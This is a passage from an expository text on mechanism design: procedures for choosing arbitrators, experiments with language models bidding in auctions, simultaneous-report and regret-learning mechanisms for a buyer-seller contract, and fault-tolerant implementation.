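Some problems have no useful strategy-proof mechanism. De Clippel, Eliaz and Knight note in *On the Selection of Arbitrators* that strategy-proofness leads to dictatorship when two parties must agree on an arbitrator and can't pay each other. They compared a common simultaneous procedure with a two-stage one they designed to keep backward induction short.

Under the common procedure, veto-rank, each party strikes two of five candidates and ranks the other three. The job goes to the candidate with the best combined rank among those neither party struck. Suppose both parties like candidates *a* and *b* best, but in opposite order. If both report honestly, *a* and *b* tie. Either party can get its own favourite by striking the other's, but if both do so, they end up with someone they both like less.

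Under shortlisting, one party names three candidates and the other picks one of them. Suppose the first party ranks the candidates *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*, *e* and the second ranks them *e*, *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*. The first party sees that its own favourite, *a*, is among the second party's top three, so it offers *a* along with *b* and *d*, the second party's two least preferred candidates. The second party then picks *a*.

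De Clippel and colleagues had 158 students play one of the procedures for 40 rounds. They counted an outcome as bad if both parties would have preferred someone else, or if either party got one of its bottom two candidates.

| First party's ranking | Second party's ranking | Honest players, veto-rank | Bad outcomes, veto-rank | Bad outcomes, shortlisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a b c d e* | *e d c b a* | 50% | 27% | 18% |
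| *a b c d e* | *b a c d e* | 43% | 9% | 3% |
| *a b c d e* | *c b a d e* | 31% | 12% | 11% |
| *a b c d e* | *e c a b d* | 26% | 21% | 10% |

Shortlisting did significantly better for every pair of rankings except the third. The monetary gains were small, at 3 to 5 cents per pair in the three cases where the total could vary. Still, this two-stage procedure outperformed a simultaneous one among people with no special training, which ten- and twenty-step mechanisms have not done.

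In the third case, the first party could have offered *b*, a compromise that both rank second, but many offered *a* with the two candidates nobody wants, and some second parties picked one of those two. De Clippel and colleagues attribute this to anger at the first party's greed, since second parties rarely retaliated under the second pair of rankings, where no such compromise existed. But retaliation was also cheaper in the third case, where a second party could give up 25 cents to cost the first party 75, or 33 cents per dollar of loss imposed. Under the second pair of rankings, it cost at least 50 cents per dollar, above the range Aghion and colleagues cite.

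Intentions probably matter as well. De Clippel and colleagues cite an experiment by Armin Falk and others in which responders refused an 80–20 split 44 per cent of the time when the proposer could have offered equal shares, but only 9 per cent of the time when the proposer's only alternative was to keep everything. Responders gave up the same amount by refusing in both cases.

### Language models in auctions

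Older language models, at least, also bid better in a clock auction. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) had four models bid against copies of themselves, in groups of three, for objects worth between $0 and $49. Bidders in their clock auction didn't learn when others had dropped out.

| Model | Average bid minus value, sealed bid | Average exit price minus value, clock |
|---|---|---|
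| Claude 3.5 Haiku | −$0.5 | −$0.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | −$1.6 | −$1.2 |
| GPT-4o | −$3.3 | −$0.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −$5.3 | −$0.3 |

The models bid too little, whereas people in such auctions tend to bid too much. This may be because the models' most common written plan was to bid just below the object's value to keep a profit, which makes sense when winners pay their own bids but not in these auctions.

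*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports that a clock auction in which bidders could see others leave reduced people's average bidding error from 9.3 to 3.5 per cent and GPT-4o's from 10.7 to 0.8 per cent. GPT-5-mini, a reasoning model, had an error of only 1.4 per cent with sealed bids. In the clock auction, it stated the dominant strategy but never completed the series of decisions, so the experiment recorded no bids from it. Zhu and colleagues likewise note that more capable models already bid almost truthfully and have little to gain from a simpler format. A long series of easy choices may be harder for such models than one choice that takes some thought.

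Zhu and colleagues also tested different instructions while keeping the sealed-bid format. Telling models that a bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, reduced the average size of their errors from $3.20 to $1.95, although the reduction narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for all 20 prompts tested. None of the 600 plans the models wrote with this prompt repeated the point, so their stated reasoning did not reliably show whether the explanation had helped. Asking models to think about their opponents' bids increased the average error size from $3.16 to $3.93.

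That last result makes sense in a strategy-proof auction, where beliefs about opponents are a distraction. It doesn't show that such prompts would do harm in a Moore–Repullo mechanism, where the buyer can't choose well without beliefs about the seller.

Zhu and colleagues also tested a procedure that matches students to schools. When asked to rank all the schools, the four models put 1 to 8 per cent of school pairs in the wrong order. In an obviously strategy-proof version, the models answered a series of simpler questions, such as whether a given school was the student's favourite among those left. Two models made no mistakes, while Gemma answered 1.4 per cent of the questions wrongly and Claude 8.2 per cent. The researchers caution that the two error rates measure different things, so they don't establish that the simpler questions helped.

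### What a designer gives up

When a mechanism can use money and only has to decide who gets an object or a contract, requiring obvious strategy-proofness mainly limits the choice of format. Li shows that every obviously strategy-proof mechanism for such problems is essentially a "personal-clock auction", a generalised clock auction in which each player may face a different price. Li (2019) corrects a corner case of this theorem in *Online Appendix for Obviously Strategy-Proof Mechanisms*.

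Without money, the loss can be larger. In Top Trading Cycles, a strategy-proof procedure, each person owns an object and points to the one they like best, and people who form a closed circle trade. Li proved that no obviously strategy-proof mechanism can produce its results for three or more people. Itai Ashlagi and Yannai Gonczarowski showed the same for the standard school-matching procedure under some of the priorities schools may give students. Zhu and colleagues had to choose priorities for which a simpler version exists. The stricter levels of the Pycia–Troyan scale exclude still more mechanisms, and Brown and colleagues think that mechanisms other than dictatorships rarely meet them at every point.

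Splitting a strategy-proof mechanism into stages doesn't by itself make it simple, because players can then react to earlier moves. Wang and Zheng (2025), in *On the Dominance of Truth-telling in Gradual Mechanisms*, consider a second-price auction in which the second bidder sees the first one's bid. Suppose the second bidder plans to bid $11 if she sees a bid of $10, and zero otherwise. A first bidder who values the object at $10 would then lose by bidding $10 but win it for nothing by bidding $9. The second bidder may have no good reason for such a plan, but the first can no longer be sure that bidding honestly is best.

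Wang and Zheng find that in an ascending auction, the auctioneer can reveal everything that happened at earlier prices without causing this problem. At the current price, the auctioneer can reveal bidders' choices only after two of them have decided to stay.

No mechanism with obviously dominant strategies can achieve the half-price contract that the buyer and seller wanted, with a price of 35 or 10, either. In any mechanism that achieves this contract, someone must make the first move that depends on the value. If the seller makes it, he can get 10 points from the move for a low value and 35 from the move for a high value, so the low-value move can't be obviously dominant. If the buyer makes it and the good is worth 70, she can get 35 points by being honest and 60 by lying. The same argument applies to simultaneous moves. Adding stages can't help, because obvious dominance already fails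 at that first move.

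## Guarantees that survive weak reasoning or learning

Since obviously dominant strategies can't deliver the half-price contract, a designer who wants it has to assume something about how the players think or learn. Subgame perfection is a strong assumption, because the seller must trust the buyer's judgement even after she does something he was sure she wouldn't do. Some newer mechanisms work under weaker assumptions.

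### Trust that ends at the first surprise

Initial rationalizability is a much weaker standard. It assumes that players choose rationally at each turn, given what they believe at that moment. They also start out believing that the others are rational, that the others believe the same of them, and so on. If something happens that a player thought impossible, that player may believe anything afterwards.

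Müller (2013), in *Robust Implementation in Weakly Rationalizable Strategies*, calls this standard "weak rationalizability" and compares it with two stronger ones. Under one, players who see a surprising move expect everyone to choose rationally from then on. Under the other, they look for an explanation that makes the move rational.

The original buyer's game fails under the weak standard. Suppose the good is worth 70 and the seller starts out certain that the buyer will say "high". If she says "low", he may believe that she would refuse even a counter-offer that suits her, so he accepts her announcement. A buyer who expects this earns 60 points by lying. If the seller still expected her to play sensibly after she said "low", he would challenge her.

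Müller studies whether stages still help a designer who assumes so little, in settings where players may not know one another's preferences. Stages don't help if the designer only needs to come close to the target, because one-shot mechanisms can approximate the same targets. But staged mechanisms can exactly achieve some targets that no one-shot mechanism can. Müller's general proof uses a mechanism with infinitely many moves, although finite ones are enough in his examples.

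### Two reports at the same time

Much more is possible when the players know the state, as the buyer and seller do. Chen, Holden and colleagues (2023), in *Getting dynamic implementation to work*, introduce Simultaneous Report mechanisms, which have two stages and can implement any social choice function under initial rationalizability. For the half-price contract, with prices and fines chosen for illustration, such a mechanism could work like this:

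1. The buyer and the seller report the value at the same time. They trade at 35 if both say "high" and at 10 if both say "low".
2. If the reports differ, the buyer pays a fine of 50 and may buy the good for 45. Buying confirms a report of "high", and refusing confirms "low". The seller receives her fine if her choice confirms his report. Otherwise he pays a fine of 50 himself.

At a price of 45, the buyer gains 25 points by buying a good worth 70 and would lose 25 by buying one worth 20. The table lists the buyer's payoff first, then the seller's, assuming the buyer makes this last choice sensibly.

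| Reports | Good worth 70 | Good worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both "high" | 35, 35 | −15, 35 |
| Both "low" | 60, 10 | 10, 10 |
| Buyer "low", seller "high" | −25, 95 | −50, −50 |
| Buyer "high", seller "low" | −25, −5 | −50, 50 |

The buyer can make her last choice without any beliefs about the seller. If the seller expects her to choose sensibly, he does best to report the true value whatever she reports. If the good is worth 70, reporting "high" earns him 35 points instead of −5 when she reports "high", and 95 instead of 10 when she reports "low". If it is worth 20, reporting "low" earns him 50 instead of 35 when she reports "high", and 10 instead of −50 when she reports "low". If the buyer expects him to be honest, she is honest too, because a mismatch between their reports would leave her 60 points worse off whatever the good is worth.

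This takes about as many steps of reasoning as the original mechanism. But the seller makes his only decision before he sees any move by the buyer, so she can't surprise him, and his trust in her at the start is enough.

Chen and colleagues report that a Simultaneous Report mechanism did well at getting subjects to tell the truth, with and without uncertainty about the state. It also led to efficient investment when both sides could invest before trading. It outperformed various earlier mechanisms on truth-telling and efficiency. Subjects were willing to use it when they had the choice, whereas buyers in Fehr and colleagues' experiment with large fines usually chose not to use theirs.

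### Fear and revenge in the new mechanism

The example suggests one reason for the better results. Let *r* be the chance, in the buyer's view, that the seller will report honestly. If her good is worth 70, she expects

35*r* − 25(1 − *r*) from the truth and −25*r* + 60(1 − *r*) from a lie.

A buyer therefore expects more points from honesty than from lying if *r* is above 59 per cent. Buyers in Melbourne believed, on average, that sellers had a 70 per cent chance of responding correctly to the truth and a 59 per cent chance of doing so to a lie. A buyer who takes the midpoint, about 64 per cent, expects 13.4 points from honesty in this mechanism and 5.6 from lying. With the same belief, she would have lied in the three-stage mechanism, where lying guaranteed at least 20 points. In this mechanism, her worst outcome is −25 whether she lies or not.

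A larger fine also helps more reliably than before. If both fines are *F*, honesty is the better choice when *r* is above (35 + *F*)/(45 + 2*F*), and this threshold falls towards one half as *F* grows.

But larger fines still make revenge cheaper. With fines of 50, a buyer caught in a lie gives up 25 points by refusing to buy and costs the seller 145, or 17 cents for each dollar the seller loses. That is at the bottom of the range Aghion and colleagues cite, so some buyers might refuse. They may resent the seller less than they would after a challenge, though, because he reported without knowing what they had said.

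Sun (2015), in *Three Essays on Implementation Theory*, describes a two-stage mechanism with the same guarantee and shows that its off-path payments can be arbitrarily small. Another mechanism in the thesis also keeps all payments small, but it requires long chains of backward induction. The players report the state in turn over *K* rounds, each of which settles an equal share of the outcome. They then report their own preferences, and the last player whose earlier reports don't match these pays a fine ε. The construction requires

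ξ/*K* < ε < *t*/6,

where *t* is the limit on fines and ξ is the largest difference in any player's payoff between two target outcomes. For the half-price contract, ξ is 25, so a limit of 6 points takes at least 26 rounds. Most of the subjects Katok and colleagues tested failed to complete a chain of twenty moves, so this mechanism is unlikely to suit inexperienced players.

### Which small errors it withstands

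Chen and colleagues show that their mechanisms are robust to small amounts of incomplete information, which the 2012 theorem seems to rule out. The half-price contract violates Maskin monotonicity, so under that theorem, some arbitrarily small doubt about the state should give any staged mechanism for it a wrong equilibrium.

The two results are consistent because they allow for different kinds of uncertainty. Sun's guarantee holds in all nearby environments with private values, where each player knows their own preferences but may be slightly unsure about the others'. The 2012 theorem also allows players to be slightly unsure about their own preferences.

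If the buyer knows the value and only the seller's signal is noisy, her choice at a price of 45 still reveals the truth. As long as the seller's signal is wrong less than 15 per cent of the time, the fines above mean he should report it honestly, whatever he expects her to report. His report is then reliable enough that she should be honest too.

If the buyer's own signal is also noisy, and low signals are more reliable than high ones, the bad equilibrium of the three-stage mechanism can return. In that equilibrium, both sides always report "low", because the buyer would treat an unexpected "high" from the seller as a mistake and refuse to buy. The theorem therefore applies to the Simultaneous Report mechanism too.

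A designer therefore needs to know whether the players are sure of their own payoffs. A firm buying a standard part probably knows what the part is worth to its business, but a firm buying an untested technology may not.

### A one-shot mechanism for players who minimise regret

Even initial rationalizability requires players to reason about one another. Banerjee, Chen and Sun (2025), in *Correlated equilibrium implementation*, replace this requirement with learning. In their one-shot mechanism, every correlated equilibrium leads to the target outcome, and nobody pays a fine. Players who use certain regret-minimising learning rules approach correlated equilibrium over time, so they should reach the target without working out anyone else's strategy.

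Their theorem states that such a mechanism exists exactly when the social choice function satisfies Maskin monotonicity. It assumes that the players know the state and that the designer can use money and lotteries. Monotonicity is necessary because every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium, so Maskin's original argument still applies.

Banerjee and colleagues illustrate the mechanism with a buyer who values a good at 20 or 12 and a seller whose cost is 8 or 2. The target is a sale at 10, or at 6 if the value and the cost are both low. Each player reports both the value and the cost twice. The designer then randomly picks one second report to propose an outcome and one first report to test it.

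Suppose the value is 12 and the cost is 8, but the buyer's second report gives the cost as 2. That report would lead to a sale at 6, and the seller would lose 2. The designer has a test outcome ready, in which the seller provides half a unit for 3. With a cost of 8, the seller loses only 1 under the test outcome, so he prefers it to the sale. With a cost of 2, he would earn 2 from the test outcome and 4 from the sale, so he would prefer the sale. The seller's first report gives his true cost, so it shows that the buyer lied.

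To keep first reports honest, the designer sometimes uses them to choose a different outcome after a challenge. For example, the seller might have to sell at 4 if he reported a low cost but not trade at all if he reported a high one. Three fines complete the rules, where η is larger than any gain a player could make from changing the outcome:

- A player pays 2η if another player's first report about their own preferences triggers a test of this player's second report.
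- A player pays a tiny fine if their first report about another player conflicts with what that player reports.
- A player pays η if another player's first report about them would trigger a test of their own second report.

If a player lies in the second report and the lie would lead to a wrong outcome, monotonicity ensures that someone now prefers a test outcome. If another player prefers one, the liar pays 2η. If only the liar does, the tiny fines lead the others to report the liar's preferences correctly, and the liar pays η. Lying therefore can't be part of a correlated equilibrium. The paper's proof still refers to a betting rule that the basic mechanism doesn't include, so its details may need revision.

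The mechanism has no stages, so there are no later branches that could go unvisited. A learner who knows the rules and sees the others' messages can calculate what it would have earned from each message it could have sent.

### A simulated trade

Banerjee and colleagues simulated a buyer with a value of 12 and a seller with a cost of 8. Both first chose messages at random, then favoured those they most regretted not sending. The table compares the new mechanism with two others under the same kind of learning.

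| Mechanism | Rounds before play settled | Transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Banerjee and colleagues' mechanism | about 200 | lower than in the Nash mechanism |
| An earlier mechanism for Nash equilibrium | typically 2,500 or more | significantly higher |
| A variant in the spirit of Abreu and Matsushima | about 5,000 | continue throughout, larger than the gains from trade |

The difference in speed is large, but the simulation covers only one of the four states, and the target violates monotonicity across all four. If the cost is 2 and the value rises from 12 to 20, the target price rises from 6 to 10. But the sale at 6 doesn't fall in the buyer's ranking, just as in the half-price contract. Exposing the lie would require a test outcome that gives her more than one unit, and the rules allow at most one. By the paper's theorem, no mechanism of this kind can achieve the target in every state.

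The regret formula in the paper compares a player's past play with sending a single fixed message throughout. Minimising that regret generally ensures only a coarse correlated equilibrium, which the theorem doesn't cover. Banerjee and colleagues rely on a result by Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell that instead uses, for each message a player has sent, how much the player would have gained by replacing it with another every time.

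### Paying learners to change course

A designer can also keep a game with several equilibria and pay learners to move towards the best one. Zhang and colleagues mention companion work that does this with payments whose average shrinks to zero. Yorulmaz and Başar consider a harder case, in which a mediator doesn't know the players' payoffs and must find the best equilibrium while steering the players towards it.

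The target is an extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator privately recommends a move at each point a player reaches and no player gains by disobeying. The mediator knows the rules of the game, the odds of any chance events and its own objective. After each round, it sees the path of play, but not what the players would have done at points the game did not reach.

The mediator learns the players' payoffs by offering bonuses. To measure how far an action's payoff falls short of the player's best, it pays a fixed bonus for that action over a block of rounds. If the player chooses the action at least three quarters of the time, the bonus is roughly large enough to close the gap, and if the player chooses it at most a quarter of the time, the bonus is too small. Further tests narrow the range of possible gaps.

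In a staged game, the mediator also pays players to follow a path towards the point it wants to study, which can give them practice on branches they would otherwise avoid. But halving the chance of reaching a point roughly quadruples the number of rounds guaranteed to be enough to study it.

The mediator uses these estimates to improve its recommendations and pays players to follow them. For *n* players and *T* rounds, the payments are:

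| What happened in the round | Payment to a player |
|---|---|
| Everyone followed the recommendations | *T*^(−1/8) |
| This player did, but someone else did not | 8*nT*^(1/8) |
| This player did not | 0 |

If the highest payoff in the game itself is 1, then with two players and a million rounds, the ordinary bonus is about 0.18 and the larger payment is about 90. The larger payment protects obedient players against the others' disobedience. As more players obey, the mediator has to pay it less often.

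Yorulmaz and Başar prove that, with high probability and apart from logarithmic factors, average payments shrink at the rate *T*^(−1/8). The gap between actual and recommended play and the mediator's shortfall from its best equilibrium both shrink at the rate *T*^(−1/4). At these rates, halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds, and halving either of the other two takes 16 times as many. Total payments keep growing, and in the example, bonuses alone would come to about 172,000 per player if everyone always obeyed. This might be acceptable in training, where the payments are only reward numbers, but much less so in a real market.

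The proof also assumes that players learn separately in each "context", a label the mediator shows them before the round. When a label returns, each player must resume learning where they left off under that label. A neural network that applies what it learned in one context to another may not meet this condition. Yorulmaz and Başar suggest relaxing this assumption in future work.

The method was tested on simulated learners. In a Stag Hunt game, each player earned 1 if both chose stag and 0.6 if both chose hare. If they chose differently, the one who chose hare earned 0.7 and the other nothing. Across 20 runs, players soon followed the recommendations, but the recommendations improved more slowly. This was an easy test because both choosing stag was already an equilibrium. In ten runs of Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker, payments and both gaps fell after an initial period.

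Steering could in principle select the honest pattern in the buyer's game over the two patterns with lies. But if the good's value is a chance event in the game, the mediator sees it after each round, and a court that saw the value wouldn't need the mechanism. A developer may know the value during training, though, and could pay agents to be honest then. Once the payments stopped, honest play would again give the seller no practice at challenging lies.

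### Careless, faulty and shallow players

In *Price & Choose*, Echenique and Núñez (2022) present a mechanism in which the first player sets a price for each option and the second player chooses an option and pays its price. The prices must add up to zero. They ask what happens to this mechanism if the second player may choose slightly badly.

Suppose a garden is worth 10 points to the first player and 40 to the second, while a garage is worth 30 to the first and 10 to the second. If the first player sets the prices the second must pay at 15 for the garden and −15 for the garage, the second gets 25 points from either option. The first player gets 25 from the garden but only 15 from the garage.

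If the second player may overlook differences of up to ε points, a cautious first player can lower the garden's price by slightly more than ε/2 and raise the garage's price by the same amount. The second player then reliably chooses the garden, which has the higher total value. This is worthwhile for the first player as long as ε is below 10, the difference in total value between the options. If ε is above 10, she prefers prices that guarantee her 20 points either way, and the second player may choose the garage. The mechanism thus tolerates some carelessness, but it is designed only for efficient outcomes and can't implement every target.

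Kfir Eliaz considered more extreme mistakes in 2002. In his model of fault-tolerant implementation, up to *k* of *n* players may behave in any way at all, and nobody knows who they are. The others must still find their strategies optimal whatever the faulty players do. Eliaz proved that a designer can achieve any target that satisfies no veto power and a form of monotonicity adapted to *k*, provided that *k* is less than *n*/2 − 1. The result therefore requires at least five players to tolerate one faulty player and at least seven to tolerate two, so it doesn't apply to a contract between one buyer and one seller.

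In 2019, Geoffroy de Clippel, Rene Saran and Roberto Serrano found that a designer can hardly achieve more than usual by exploiting the mistakes of level-k players, who underestimate one another. Ordinary incentive compatibility requires that players can't gain by misreporting their preferences when everyone else is honest. A target must satisfy a slightly weaker version of this condition if it is to work whatever level-0 players do.

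In the Simultaneous Report example, if level-0 players toss a coin at every choice, both sides are honest for either value only from level 3 onwards. A level-1 buyer with a good worth 70 lies because she thinks the seller is honest only half the time. A level-1 seller says "high" whatever the good is worth, partly because he expects the buyer to choose at random at the end. At level 2, the seller is honest, but a buyer with a good worth 20 says "high" to match the level-1 seller. If level-0 players are honest instead, everyone above them is honest too, so the guarantee depends on what the designer assumes about level-0 players.

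The table sets out what each approach requires. A dash means that the work behind the guarantee reports no such test.

| Assumption about players | Rules that can be implemented | Tests with people | Tests with learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial rationalizability, state known to the players | any social choice function | more truthful and efficient than rival mechanisms | — |
| Regret minimisation that leads to correlated equilibrium, state known to the players | Maskin-monotonic functions | — | settled in about 200 rounds in one state of a trading problem |
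| Regret minimisation within each context, with payments from a mediator | the mediator's best extensive-form correlated equilibrium | — | Stag Hunt and Kuhn poker |
| Second mover nearly maximises, first mover expects the worst | efficient outcomes, using prices | — | — |
| Fewer than *n*/2 − 1 faulty players, at least three players | rules with no veto power and adapted monotonicity | — | — |
| Level-k reasoning, any level-0 behaviour | functions that meet a slightly weakened incentive compatibility condition | — | — |
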